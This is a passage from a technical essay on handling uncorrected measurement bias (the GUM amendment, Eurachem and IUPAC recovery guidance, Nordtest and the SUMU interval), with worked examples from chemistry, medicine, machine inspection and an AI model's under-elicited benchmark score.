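The only amendment under way concerns nonlinear models. JCGM circulated a draft in July 2025 that changes clause 4.1.4 and one worked example, and began the final circulation that December. The draft adds a shift to the estimate itself. If the side of a square measures 10 cm with a standard uncertainty of 1 cm, the usual estimate of its area is 100 cm². The amended formula adds half the second derivative times the variance, which is 1 cm² in this case, and gives 101 cm².

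Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, explains that the GUM reports the average of the values the measurand might have, and grants that the result may look counter-intuitive. It does if bias means the average result minus the true value. Suppose the true side of a square is 10 cm, so its area is 100 cm², and readings of the side scatter around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The squared readings average 101 cm² and the amended estimates average 102 cm², so the shift doubles the bias here. The formula makes sense for someone judging what the side might be after one reading, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who cares about long-run coverage.

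### Reasons for leaving a bias in

JCGM justifies not correcting a bias by the expense of calculating a separate correction and uncertainty for every reading. That reason is weaker now that a computer can apply a whole calibration curve at almost no cost. But a laboratory cannot build the curve into an instrument whose software it cannot change, and some laboratories may not correct even if they could.

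The network of analytical laboratories Eurachem set out the decision in a 2017 leaflet, Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*. In brief:

1. If the bias is negligible, leave it alone, because removing it takes resources.
2. If it isn't, try to change the method so that the bias disappears.
3. If that is impossible or impractical, check the rules. Regulations may require a correction or forbid one.
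4. If the choice is free, correct only when the estimate of the bias is reliable and the correction suits every kind of sample the method is for. Correcting a bias of unknown cause is not generally advisable.
5. Correct only if this usefully reduces the uncertainty.
6. If a significant bias stays in, decide how to report it.

The unknown causes in step 4 matter in practice because correcting for a bias that nobody can explain could make a good result worse. Suppose a laboratory tests its method on a certified powder and finds 10% too little lead, but its customers send river mud. If the laboratory doesn't know why the method misses lead in the powder, it doesn't know whether the method misses the same share in the mud.

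When a method defines the measurand, the method has no bias by definition, although a laboratory may still carry it out badly.

Step 6 is the least helpful. Eurachem finds it difficult to give clear guidance there and lists three options from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC): do nothing, report the bias separately, or include it in the uncertainty.

### Does a correction have to reduce the uncertainty?

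Step 5 has a precise form. According to Eurachem, a correction is worth making only if its own uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty that comes from leaving the bias in. Take the AI model's score again, with a standard uncertainty of 2.5 and a true shortfall of 4 points, but suppose now that the testers have to estimate the shortfall with a standard uncertainty u_b. The root-mean-square error is

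- √(2.5² + 4²) = 4.7 points without a correction,
- √(2.5² + 1²) = 2.7 points with one, if u_b = 1,
- √(2.5² + 5²) = 5.6 points with one, if u_b = 5.

The break-even point is u_b = 4, the size of the bias, as the rule implies. If u_b is larger than that, correcting for the bias is worse than leaving it in.

However, this calculation uses the true shortfall, and the testers have only an estimate of 4 points, give or take 5. The true shortfall could be 9, or the score could even be a point too high, and this uncertainty affects the uncorrected score as much as the corrected one. Given what the testers know, the uncorrected score has a root-mean-square error of √(2.5² + 4² + 5²) = 6.9 points, against 5.6 after correction. By this calculation, correcting always helps, however poor the estimate, so under Eurachem's rule no one would ever leave a bias uncorrected.

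The rule makes sense for people who know that large biases are rare. If biases in tests of this kind vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, an estimate of 4 ± 5 is mostly noise. The best correction is then 4 × 2²/(2² + 5²), or about 0.6 points, so leaving the score at 62 is nearly right. If u_b were 1 instead of 5, the best correction would be 3.2 points, and leaving it out would be a mistake. A chemist with a well-validated method may have good reason to expect small biases on either side of zero, but testers who suspect under-elicitation don't, because it can only lower the score.

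### Pavese's objection

Pavese (2012), in *Corrections and input quantities in GUM-compliant models*, doubts that corrections are as reliable as JCGM assumes. A correction comes from a model of the measurement, which may omit influences or use wrong values for those it includes, and the measurand may not have a single value. The correction may then be no better known than the result. Pavese calls it a "very strong assumption" that the error left after correction averages zero, and cites how often laboratories disagree when they measure the same thing.

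He therefore thinks that when a correction isn't trusted, enlarging the uncertainty does much less harm than altering the measured value. When a comparison between national laboratories reveals a systematic difference that nobody can explain, their mutual recognition arrangement already requires a larger uncertainty but doesn't advise changing the value.

The disagreements between laboratories are real, but they don't support leaving a known bias in. Pavese attributes them mainly to effects that nobody noticed, which distort corrected and uncorrected results alike. The comparison rule is better evidence for leaving a bias in, but it covers unexplained differences, where it may be unclear which laboratory is wrong. Leaving the value alone also amounts to making a correction of zero. Pavese warns that a laboratory that has calculated a correction of zero and one that has skipped the correction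 may report the same interval, but only the first has grounds for it.

Pavese proposes treating each correction as an ordinary input to the model rather than as a separate step. Each correction has a distribution, centred on the estimated bias where there is one, and a computer repeatedly draws random values of all the inputs and calculates the result. This is tidier, and it carries the correction's uncertainty through automatically. But if the distribution for a correction centres on 4, the calculated results shift by 4 as well, so the laboratory has still made a correction. The laboratory must still decide whether to trust the estimate of 4, and Pavese concedes that this question has no easy or universal answer.

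### Medical laboratories

Medical laboratories face several of these obstacles at once. ISO/TS 20914, *Medical laboratories* (2019), notes that they make the vast majority of their measurements with commercial instruments and packaged reagent kits. Its uncertainty estimates assume that any medically significant known bias has already been eliminated. *Bias and measurement uncertainty*, an article in the trade magazine *Pathology in Practice*, assigns that job to the manufacturers. Ideally, manufacturers would also document their calibration steps for the laboratories, but they rarely do, and a laboratory that recalibrates a test itself may introduce a new bias.

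Westgard (2021), in *Uncertainty in How to Calculate Measurement Uncertainty*, asks what a laboratory should do when the bias is still there. ISO offers three formulas for the standard uncertainty:

| What the laboratory has | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Its own long-term scatter, u_Rw | u_Rw |
| The calibrator's uncertainty, u_cal, as well | √(u_Rw² + u_cal²) |
| A correction for bias, with uncertainty u_bias, as well | √(u_Rw² + u_cal² + u_bias²) |

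None of the three formulas covers a significant bias that the laboratory can neither remove nor correct. Westgard calls this the "missing option 4" and says that such biases are common in practice. Regulators or accreditation bodies may not permit a laboratory to correct the results it reports, which would also rule out the third formula. In a note to its definition of uncertainty, ISO says that people sometimes include uncertainty components instead of correcting, but the note doesn't explain how to calculate them. A Spanish group adds the squared bias under the square root and credits this formula to the ISO document, but Westgard could not find it there.

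Westgard prefers to shift the interval and leave the reported result alone, which is the idea behind SUMU. He sees no reason why a ban on correcting results should extend to the interval used to interpret them. In one of his examples, the true value is 100, the readings have a standard deviation of 10, and the bias is +20, so a typical result is 120. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives an interval from 76 to 164. Shifting the interval instead gives 80.4 to 119.6, which is less than half as wide and centres on the true value. However, the shifted interval excludes the reported result of 120, which someone would have to explain to the doctor.

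In most cases the doctor won't see either interval. ISO advises against routinely reporting uncertainty with patients' results, and recommends only that laboratories make it available on request. A doctor who receives only the number 120 has a result that contains the full bias, whichever formula the laboratory used for the interval.

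## Estimating a bias and its uncertainty from reference materials and recovery studies

A laboratory must estimate a bias before it can correct it or widen an interval to allow for it. It usually does this by measuring something whose value is already known and seeing how far the average reading is from that value. Neither the known value nor the average is exact, so the estimated bias has its own uncertainty.

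### Measuring a certified reference material

A certified reference material is a substance, such as powdered rock or frozen blood serum, whose certificate states how much of some component it contains and with what uncertainty. The laboratory measures it n times, in the same way as it would measure a customer's sample. The estimated bias is

δ̂ = (mean of the n readings) − (certified value).

If single readings have a standard deviation of s, their mean has a standard uncertainty of s/√n. The certified value has a standard uncertainty u_ref. The two errors are independent, so

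u(δ̂) = √(s²/n + u_ref²).

Certificates usually give an expanded uncertainty. Linsinger (2010), in an application note on European reference materials, tells users to divide it by the coverage factor on the certificate to get the standard uncertainty, u_ref. Some certificates instead give a 95% confidence interval for the mean of several laboratories' results, and the right divisor is then Student's t for that number of laboratories. For example, if a certificate gives ±0.5, u_ref is 0.25 with a coverage factor of 2, but 0.16 if the interval comes from four laboratories, for which t is 3.18.

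Koch (2010), in teaching slides titled *Measurement Uncertainty*, has an example with a certified value of 11.5 and twelve readings that average 11.9. The estimated bias is +0.4, or +3.48%. The readings have a standard deviation of 2.2% and the certified value has a standard uncertainty of 2.21%, so

u(δ̂) = √(2.2²/12 + 2.21²) = √(0.40 + 4.88) = 2.3%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the reference material's certificate. Taking a thousand readings instead of twelve would lower it only to 2.2%, so a laboratory that wants a better estimate needs a reference material with a smaller certified uncertainty.

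### Testing whether the bias is significant

To test whether the bias could be zero, the laboratory checks whether |δ̂|/u(δ̂) exceeds about 2, or a larger value of Student's t if the uncertainty comes from few readings. In Koch's example the ratio is 3.48/2.3 = 1.5, so the bias is not significant. Here u(δ̂) includes the certificate's uncertainty because the true value of the material may not be 11.5. Without it, the ratio would be 3.48/0.64 = 5.5, which shows only that the readings don't average 11.5 in the long run, not that the method reads high. The measuring machine that reads 4.0 μm low has a significant bias, because its estimate has an uncertainty of √(0.8² + 1.5²) = 1.7 μm and the ratio is 2.4.

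Two intervals can overlap even when the values differ significantly, so checking for overlap is not a substitute for this test. Possolo (2020), in *Evaluating, Expressing, and Propagating Measurement Uncertainty for NIST Reference Materials*, gives the example of a blood serum certified to contain 39.4 ± 0.8 ng/mL of a form of vitamin D. A user measures 37.45 ± 1.75 ng/mL. The intervals overlap between 38.6 and 39.2 ng/mL, but the difference of 1.95 ng/mL has a standard uncertainty of √(0.4² + 0.875²) = 0.96 ng/mL, which gives a ratio of 2.03. If the user's method had no bias, a difference this large would occur only about 4% of the time. The intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds the sum of the two expanded uncertainties, here 2.55 ng/mL, but a difference of 1.92 ng/mL is already significant.

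The test can find a significant bias in a method that has none. The Association for Laboratory Medicine, a British professional body, suggests measuring the reference material in duplicate at least five times, and its spreadsheet for the test sets the rate of these false alarms at 5% by default. A hospital laboratory that checks 20 unbiased methods this way has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" bias.

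It can also miss a real bias. With the uncertainty of 2.3% in Koch's example, a true bias of 4.6% has only an even chance of being significant. Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, written for IUPAC and two other bodies, therefore require a laboratory that finds no significant bias to keep u(δ̂) in its uncertainty budget anyway. (Correcting only when the test finds a significant bias also affects the coverage.)

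Measuring a bias can be worthwhile even if the bias proves small, because the measurement can reduce the uncertainty. *Treatment of random and systematic effects*, from a University of Tartu online course, gives the example of a pipette with a nominal volume of 10.00 mL and manufacturer's limits of ±0.03 mL. If every value within the limits is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 0.03/√3 = 0.017 mL. Calibration in the laboratory gives a volume of 10.006 mL with a standard uncertainty of 0.0018 mL. The correction is only 0.006 mL, but calibration reduces this component of the uncertainty almost tenfold.

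### Additive and proportional biases

A contaminated reagent may add the same amount to every result, which is an additive bias. An extraction that always leaves a fifth of the substance behind causes a proportional one. Many methods have some of both, so that for a true value Y

average reading = a + b × Y,

and the bias is δ = a + (b − 1) × Y. Measuring a single reference material gives the total bias at one level, which is not enough to separate a from b.

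Two materials may not be enough either. An exercise in the University of Tartu's *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* has four determinations of bias, in grams per 100 grams:

| Reference value | Found | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 26.3 | 26.9 | +0.6 |
| 26.3 | 27.2 | +0.9 |
| 19.6 | 20.1 | +0.5 |
| 19.6 | 20.4 | +0.8 |

An additive bias of 0.70 and a proportional bias of 3.0% both fit these results. The proportional bias would be 0.79 at the higher level and 0.59 at the lower one. Repeated determinations at the same level differ by 0.3, so these results cannot distinguish the two. For a sample that reads 25, the corrected result is 24.3 either way. But a sample that reads 5.0 has a corrected value of 4.3 if the bias is additive and 4.85 if it is proportional. The laboratory would need a reference material near 5 to find out which is right.

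### Recovery studies

For many substances no suitable reference material exists. A chemist who looks for traces of pesticide in spinach has to extract the pesticide first, and some of it stays in the spinach. To estimate how much, the chemist adds a known amount of pure pesticide, called a spike, to a second portion of the same sample and calculates the recovery

R = (spiked reading − unspiked reading) / amount added.

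Suppose the spinach measures 12 μg/kg before a spike of 20 μg/kg and 28 μg/kg after it. Then the recovery is R = (28 − 12)/20 = 0.80, and the corrected result is 12/0.80 = 15 μg/kg.

Dividing by R assumes that the loss is proportional, and the spike cannot test this. If the average unspiked reading is a + bY, adding an amount S raises it to a + b(Y + S). The difference is bS, so R equals b and the additive part a cancels. Thompson and colleagues explain that surfaces in the sample or the glassware may hold on to a fixed quantity of the substance, after which no more is lost. Suppose they hold the equivalent of 2 μg/kg. A sample that contains 10 μg/kg then reads 8, and after a spike of 20 it reads 28. The recovery is 100%, although a fifth of the original pesticide is missing. In a sample with no pesticide of its own, the recovery would be 50% for a spike of 4 μg/kg and 95% for a spike of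 40. So chemists should measure recovery at several concentrations, or at least at the one that matters most, such as a legal limit.

Small spikes also give imprecise recoveries. If each reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 μg/kg, the difference between two readings has a standard uncertainty of 0.71 μg/kg. Dividing this by the size of the spike gives an uncertainty in R of 0.035 for a 20 μg/kg spike, but 0.35 for a 2 μg/kg spike. Thompson and colleagues advise using a spike at least as large as the amount already present.

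"Recovery" has two meanings, and confusing them can make a correction wrong. *Use of the term "recovery" and "apparent recovery" in analytical procedures* (Burns, Danzer and Townshend, 2002) reserves "recovery" for the yield of an extraction step and calls the ratio of the observed value to the reference value the "apparent recovery". If an extraction yields 80% and the laboratory puts its calibration standards through the same extraction, the losses cancel and the apparent recovery is 100%. Dividing the results by 0.80 would then make them 25% too high. The R in the correction must therefore be the apparent recovery.

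The corrected result x/R has the relative uncertainty

u_corr/x_corr = √((u_x/x)² + (u_R/R)²).

To estimate u_R, the standard uncertainty of the recovery R, Thompson and colleagues recommend measuring recovery in probably at least ten different materials of the kind the method is for, and taking the standard deviation of those recoveries as the main part of u_R. Suppose that ten vegetables give an average recovery of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The customer's spinach is a single vegetable with its own recovery, so u_R is about 0.06, or 7.5% of R. If the reading of 12 μg/kg has a standard uncertainty of 0.4 μg/kg, or 3.3%, the corrected result has a standard uncertainty of √(3.3² + 7.5²) = 8.2%, and the laboratory reports 15.0 ± 2.5 μg/kg (k = 2). Dividing 0.06 by √10 would give the uncertainty of the average recovery over vegetables, and would wrongly halve the interval to ±1.2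 μg/kg.

Without the correction, the laboratory would have reported 12.0 ± 0.8 μg/kg. Some chemists object to correction because it makes results look less precise, which they fear could undermine their evidence when a food producer goes to court. Thompson and colleagues reply that the uncorrected interval is narrow only because it leaves out the bias. They recommend correcting for recovery unless there is a specific reason not to, such as a legal limit that was set with uncorrected data. If the limit for the spinach is 14 μg/kg, the uncorrected result is below it and the corrected result is above it.

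Not everyone accepted this recommendation. AOAC International, an association of analytical chemists that had helped to organise the work, accepted the scientific principles but not correction as a general policy. The international food standards on the website of the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, adopt the guidelines but omit the two sentences that recommend correction and list the exceptions. They still require laboratories to state whether they have corrected, and by how much, so that a reader can undo the correction or make it.

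### Why a spike is easier to recover

The pesticide that a chemist adds in the laboratory (the spike) sits loosely on the spinach, while some of what the plant absorbed in the field may be chemically bound to it. The spike is then easier to extract, so its recovery overestimates that of the field pesticide and the correction is too small. If the spinach contains 20 μg/kg and the method extracts 60% of it, the measured result is 12 μg/kg. Correcting for a spike recovery of 80% raises this to 15 μg/kg, which is still 25% too low. Repeating the spike experiment will not reveal this error.

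How far the problem can be reduced depends on the substance. The best spike is the same substance with a different isotope, which behaves almost identically but can be told apart by a mass spectrometer. To measure a metal, chemists can break down the sample with strong reagents so that the added and original metal end up in the same form, but this treatment might destroy a pesticide. Chemists who test for many substances at once sometimes add a single related compound instead, called an internal standard, whose recovery can be too high or too low.

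The remaining doubt belongs in the uncertainty. Suppose the chemist judges that the original pesticide is recovered 75% to 100% as well as the spike, with all values in that range equally likely. This range has a midpoint of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.25/√12 = 0.072, or 8.2% of the midpoint. The corrected result becomes 12/(0.80 × 0.875) = 17.1 μg/kg, with a relative uncertainty of √(3.3² + 7.5² + 8.2²) = 11.6%. The chemist then reports 17.1 ± 4.0 μg/kg, which includes the true value of 20 μg/kg. The 75% limit needs evidence from another source, because a spike can't provide it.

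Thompson and colleagues are not quite consistent. In their advice on uncertainty, they ask laboratories that suspect incomplete extraction of the substance to estimate the bias of the spike recovery. In their conclusions, they say that nobody should try to compensate for the bound part, and that the laboratory should state that it measured only the "available" substance. The second policy is safer for a laboratory with no evidence about the bound part, but it changes the measurand, so the result does not give the total amount of pesticide in, say, spinach.

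### Several references, other methods and other laboratories

With several reference materials, errors in the certificates partly average out. Koch adds two more materials to the first:

| Material | Bias | Standard deviation | Readings | u_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.48% | 2.2% | 12 | 2.21% |
| 2 | −0.9% | 2.0% | 7 | 1.8% |
| 3 | +2.4% | 2.8% | 10 | 1.8% |

The average bias is +1.7%. If the three certificates have independent errors, its standard uncertainty is 1.2%, about half the uncertainty from the first material alone. The average is still not significantly different from zero. It is a sensible estimate only if the method has much the same bias for all three materials. The figures are consistent with this, since the largest difference between two biases is 4.4 percentage points, with a standard uncertainty of 3.0.

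A laboratory can also measure the same samples with its own method and with a reference method, which is slower or more expensive but has no known bias. The average difference estimates the bias, and its uncertainty again combines the scatter with the uncertainty of the reference. Testers who rerun an AI model with better prompts and tools are making this kind of comparison. Thompson and colleagues consider comparison with a reference method ideal if the samples cover the full range of materials and concentrations, because the samples contain the substance in its natural form. They note that a suitable reference method may not exist.

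In a proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of one sample to many laboratories and tells each how far its result is from an assigned value. That value is often the average of the participants' results. If the results from 25 laboratories have a standard deviation of 10%, their average has a standard uncertainty of 2%, but averaging does not remove any bias that the laboratories share.

Medical external quality assessment (EQA) schemes often assign a separate value to each group of laboratories using the same or similar instruments. Kallner (2018), in *Estimation of bias using EQA materials*, suggests that hospitals use leftover samples from these schemes to estimate and compensate for bias. This costs little, and the organisers try to make the samples behave like patient samples. However, if instruments of one type typically read 8% high and a hospital's reads 9% high, comparison with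 the group value shows a bias of only about 1%. The comparison shows whether the hospital's instrument is typical of its type, which is useful for finding faults but may be a poor basis for a correction.

### The root-mean-square bias

Nordtest, a Nordic organisation for test methods, publishes a *Handbook for calculation of measurement uncertainty in environmental laboratories*, whose fourth edition dates from 2017. Its method turns the bias into an uncertainty component. For a single reference material,

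u(bias) = √(δ̂² + s²/n + u_ref²),

which in Koch's example is √(3.48² + 0.40 + 2.21²) = 4.2%. For several materials, the laboratory takes the root mean square of the biases (the square root of the average of their squares) and combines it with the average u_ref. For Koch's three materials the root mean square is 2.5%, and the total is √(2.5² + 1.9²) = 3.1%. The laboratory then combines u(bias) in quadrature with the long-term scatter of its results and doubles the total.

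Squaring the biases discards their signs. The four biases in the Tartu exercise, +0.6, +0.9, +0.5 and +0.8, have a root mean square of 0.72. If a second laboratory finds +0.6, −0.9, −0.5 and +0.8, it gets the same 0.72, although its biases average zero. The root mean square suits the second laboratory, whose bias changes unpredictably from one determination to the next. The first laboratory reads about 0.70 too high every time and could subtract this from its results.

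Suppose the first laboratory's long-term scatter is 0.3 and each of its two reference materials has a standard uncertainty of 0.2. Nordtest's method then gives an expanded uncertainty of

2 × √(0.3² + 0.72² + 0.2²) = 1.6.

If the laboratory subtracts the average bias, which has a standard uncertainty of about 0.17, it can report ±0.7 instead of ±1.6. Widening the interval to cover the bias also hides its direction from the customer. Someone buying a product that must contain at least 20 g per 100 g would want to know that a reading of 20.4 is probably too high, but they can't learn that from 20.4 ± 1.6.

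The method also counts some of the uncertainty twice. Even an unbiased laboratory will find a nonzero δ̂, because its readings scatter and the certified value is slightly off. In Koch's single-material example, these errors are typically 2.3%. They are already in δ̂, and the formula counts them again by adding s²/n and u_ref², so an unbiased laboratory would typically get √2 × 2.3% = 3.3%.

### When the reference is wrong for the sample

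All these estimates assume that the method has the same bias for the reference as for the customer's sample, and that the reference value is right up to its stated uncertainty. If δ_S is the bias for the sample and δ_R the bias for the reference material, the average error left after correction is

(δ_S − δ_R) + (certified value − true value of the reference).

The number of readings does not appear in it.

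Take the laboratory that finds 10% too little lead in a certified powder while its customers send river mud. Suppose the powder and a customer's mud both contain 50 mg/kg of lead, and the method reads 45 on average for the powder but 41 for the mud, which holds lead more tightly. The laboratory adds 5 to the result for the mud and gets 46, which is 4 too low. If single readings have a standard deviation of 3 mg/kg and the certificate is exact, this is what happens as the laboratory takes more readings of both:

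| Readings of each | Expanded uncertainty | Interval around the average result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±6.0 | 40.0 to 52.0 | 75% |
| 8 | ±3.0 | 43.0 to 49.0 | 25% |
| 32 | ±1.5 | 44.5 to 47.5 | 0.04% |

The interval narrows around 46, and the true value of 50 drops out of it.

A wrong certificate has the same effect. If it were 2 mg/kg too low, the corrected result would be 6 mg/kg too low instead of 4. If it were 4 mg/kg too high, the two errors would happen to cancel. The stated u_ref covers such an error only if the certifiers allowed for it. When a certificate's interval comes from the scatter between laboratories that all used an acid that leaves some of the lead behind, adding more such laboratories will also narrow the interval around the wrong value. *Analytical Bias* (1997) reports that laboratories and methods often differ by far more than the uncertainties individual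 laboratories state, so errors of this kind are not rare.

A mismatch between the reference material and the test sample is hard to avoid. Manufacturers dry and grind food reference materials to keep them uniform and stable, which can change how easily a substance is extracted. Thompson and colleagues note that even two specimens of cow's liver may not have the same recovery, and suggest testing livers that differ in storage time and in the animal's age, sex and breed. A recovery estimate can also stop applying as reagents and equipment change, so they recommend including a control sample in every run to check it.

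The laboratory can account for the mismatch between the reference powder and the mud by adding an uncertainty component that does not shrink with more readings. With a component of 3 mg/kg, the interval after 32 readings would be ±6.2 mg/kg instead of ±1.5 mg/kg, and would almost always contain the true value. To check whether 3 mg/kg is enough, the laboratory needs to know how much the bias varies between muds. It would learn more about this by measuring 16 different muds with both its own method and a reference method than by reading the same powder 32 times.

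## Adding the bias linearly to the expanded uncertainty

A laboratory that leaves a known bias uncorrected still has to give its customers an interval. *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (2019) points out that the GUM has no recommendation for the uncertainty of an uncorrected result. In 1997, Phillips and colleagues proposed adding the signed bias to the expanded uncertainty U, a rule they called SUMU.

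They strongly recommended correcting the bias where possible, and meant SUMU for factories where it isn't possible, for example because an instrument's software doesn't let the user apply a correction. They had noticed that some manufacturers, trying to follow the GUM, were putting the bias under the square root with the ordinary uncertainty components, which gives the wrong coverage.

They set five requirements for any method of including a bias:

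1. The stated uncertainty is at least as large as it would be after a correction, but not excessively larger.
2. If the laboratory does correct the bias, the method gives the same answer as the GUM.
3. For any coverage factor and any size of bias, the coverage is at least what it would be after a correction.
4. Other people can use both the uncertainty and the bias in their own uncertainty calculations.
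5. The method is simple and cheap.

NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, a page of its statistics handbook, repeats these requirements but gives no formula that meets them.

### Shifting the interval

If the laboratory corrected its result y for a bias δ, it would report y − δ with an expanded uncertainty of U = k·u_c. The interval would be

(y − δ) − U ≤ Y ≤ (y − δ) + U.

Grouping δ with U instead of with y gives the same interval, measured from the uncorrected result:

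y − (U + δ) ≤ Y ≤ y + (U − δ).

SUMU's upper and lower limits are these two distances:

U₊ = k·u_c − δ and U₋ = k·u_c + δ.

Here u_c is the value the laboratory would have used if it had corrected for the bias, so it includes the uncertainty of the bias estimate. For the AI model's score of 62, with δ = −4 and U = 5, the upper limit is 5 + 4 = 9 and the lower limit is 5 − 4 = 1. The testers report 62 (+9, −1), an interval from 61 to 71, which is the same as the corrected 66 ± 5.

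The lower limit of 1 is smaller than U, so SUMU meets the first requirement only if "uncertainty" means the width of the whole interval.

The measuring machine that reads 4.0 μm low comes from Phillips and colleagues' first worked example, the inspection of parts 100 mm long. With u_c = 5.3 μm and k = 2,

U₊ = 2 × 5.3 + 4.0 = 14.6 μm and U₋ = 2 × 5.3 − 4.0 = 6.6 μm.

If the machine reads exactly 100.0000 mm, the interval for the true length runs from 99.9934 to 100.0146 mm.

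Their second example is a bias from heat. The standard temperature for length measurements is 20 °C, but the factory floor averages 25 °C. For each degree, the part expands by 22 μm per metre and the machine's scale by only 9 μm, so a 100 mm part reads too long by (22 − 9) × 5 × 0.1 = 6.5 μm. To combine the two sources, they add the biases with their signs, which gives −4.0 + 6.5 = +2.5 μm. Ignoring the signs would give 10.5 μm. The standard uncertainties combine in quadrature, giving √(5.3² + 8.0²) = 9.6 μm.

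Biases can also overlap. In the last example, an accessory on the machine produces a further bias of −2.0 μm, but 30% to 50% of this is already included in the first bias of −4.0 μm. Phillips and colleagues subtract the middle of that range, 40%, so the accessory contributes −1.2 μm. The uncertainty in the overlap adds a component of 0.2/√3, or about 0.1 μm, under the square root.

| Biases included | u_c (μm) | Net bias (μm) | U₊ (μm) | U₋ (μm) |
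|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 5.3 | −4.0 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Heat | 8.0 | +6.5 | 9.4 | 22.4 |
| Machine and heat | 9.6 | +2.5 | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Machine, heat and accessory | 9.7 | +1.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 |

(Discrepancies of 0.1 are due to rounding.)

### The zero rule

When the bias is larger than U, one of the limits becomes negative. For example, with U = 10.6 μm and a bias of +15 μm, U₊ is −4.4 μm, and the whole interval lies below the reading. This is mathematically valid, but Phillips and colleagues thought it would confuse people, so they added a rule that sets negative limits to zero.

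The zero rule was designed with inspectors in mind, who accept a part only if the whole interval fits within the specification. Suppose a part must be within 50 μm of 100 mm. On the machine that reads 4.0 μm low, the inspector accepts readings from 43.4 μm below 100 mm (50 − 6.6) to 35.4 μm above it (50 − 14.6). On a machine that reads 15 μm high, an upper limit of −4.4 μm would have the inspector accept readings up to 54.4 μm above 100 mm. Parts that read between 50 and 54.4 μm over would be fine, but accepting them would look like a mistake because their readings are outside the specification. Under the zero rule, the inspector rejects everything that reads more than 50 μm over, including a part that reads 52 μm over but is probably only 37 μm over.

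In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer's position indicators read about 0.5% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.1% between indicators. If there is no other uncertainty, U is 0.2%, and the true value for a reading of 100 is between 99.3 and 99.7. SUMU raises the upper limit to 100, which makes the interval 75% wider. This does no harm here because the customer needs only 1% accuracy.

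Westgard leaves out the zero rule when comparing the schemes. In one of his cases the true value is 100, the bias is +10 and there is no scatter, so his SUMU interval is the single value 100. With the zero rule, the interval would run from 100 to 110, even though the laboratory knows the exact answer. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement not to overstate the uncertainty too much.

### Why the coverage holds for any distribution

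Suppose the laboratory knows δ exactly. The error remaining after a correction would then be e = (y − δ) − Y, and the corrected interval would contain the true value Y exactly when e is between −U and +U. Without the zero rule, the SUMU interval has the same ends as the corrected one, so it contains the true value in the same cases. The zero rule can only lengthen the interval, so SUMU's coverage is never lower than the coverage after a correction, whatever the distribution of e.

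This doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. A machine with a known bias might, apart from that bias, read exactly right four times in five and otherwise 10 μm too high or too low. The standard deviation is then 4.5 μm, so with k = 2 the corrected interval is ±8.9 μm. That interval excludes the true value whenever the machine errs by 10 μm, so its coverage is 80%. SUMU's coverage is also 80%, unless the bias is large enough for the zero rule to affect it.

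For normal errors and k = 2, SUMU has a coverage of 95.4% as long as |δ| is no larger than 2u_c. Beyond that the zero rule makes it conservative. If results run low, the lower end of the interval is then the reported result itself, which exceeds the true value only when the random error is larger than the shortfall. The upper end still falls short of the true value 2.3% of the time. Hence, for |δ| > k·u_c,

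coverage = Φ(|δ|/u_c) + Φ(k) − 1.

The coverage probability is 97.1% for a bias of 2.5u_c and 97.6% for 3u_c, and it approaches Φ(2), or 97.7%, as the bias grows. But the width of the interval, U + |δ|, grows without limit. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a machine whose interval would fill 25% of the specification if the bias were corrected. With an uncorrected bias of 4u_c, the SUMU interval fills 37.5%.

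### The same limit on both sides

Many laboratories want a single number after the "±". The simplest way to get one is to use the larger of SUMU's two limits on both sides:

y ± (U + |δ|).

This method, symmetric linear addition, has the same form as the GUM's formula for an uncorrected calibration curve and the engineers' B + 2S, although their B is a limit on an unknown bias rather than a known bias. O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005) call it SUMUMax in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*. In their simulations, it was the best way to enlarge the uncertainty for a significant bias, but always correcting the bias was better.

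For the AI model's score it gives 62 ± 9, an interval from 53 to 71. The calculation is the same as for B + 2S with the bias at its limit: the true value is above the interval 2.3% of the time and practically never below it. In general

coverage = Φ(k) + Φ(k + 2|δ|/u_c) − 1,

which is 97.7% here. The table gives both intervals for a score of 62 with u_c = 2.5 and various shortfalls.

| Shortfall | SUMU | Coverage | Symmetric | Coverage |
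|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 to 67 | 95.4% | 57 to 67 | 95.4% |
| 1.25 | 58.25 to 68.25 | 95.4% | 55.75 to 68.25 | 97.6% |
| 2.5 | 59.5 to 69.5 | 95.4% | 54.5 to 69.5 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 61 to 71 | 95.4% | 53 to 71 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 62 to 72 | 95.4% | 52 to 72 | 97.7% |
| 7.5 | 62 to 74.5 | 97.6% | 49.5 to 74.5 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 62 to 77 | 97.7% | 47 to 77 | 97.7% |

The upper ends are the same in every row, so both intervals fall below the true value 2.3% of the time. The symmetric form's higher coverage comes entirely from its lower end. The extra 8 points between 53 and 61 therefore don't help someone who worries that the model is stronger than the test suggests.

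Phillips and colleagues considered a symmetric interval and rejected it because it makes inspectors reject more parts without any economic benefit. With an interval of ± 14.6 μm, the inspector of the 100 mm parts could accept only readings within 35.4 μm of nominal. A part measured as 40 μm short would fail, although it is probably only 36 μm short and would pass under SUMU.

The "95%" label is also wrong for a symmetric interval. *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023), from Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, warns laboratories against adding a "comfort factor" to the expanded uncertainty, because the claimed coverage is then incorrect. Adding |δ| is less arbitrary, but a laboratory that does it and reports 95% understates its coverage.

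Some chemists therefore trim the interval. EURACHEM-ČR's *Odhad nejistoty chemických měření se započtením vychýlení* (2018), a guidance sheet from Eurachem's Czech branch, recommends

y ± (1.7u_c + |δ|)

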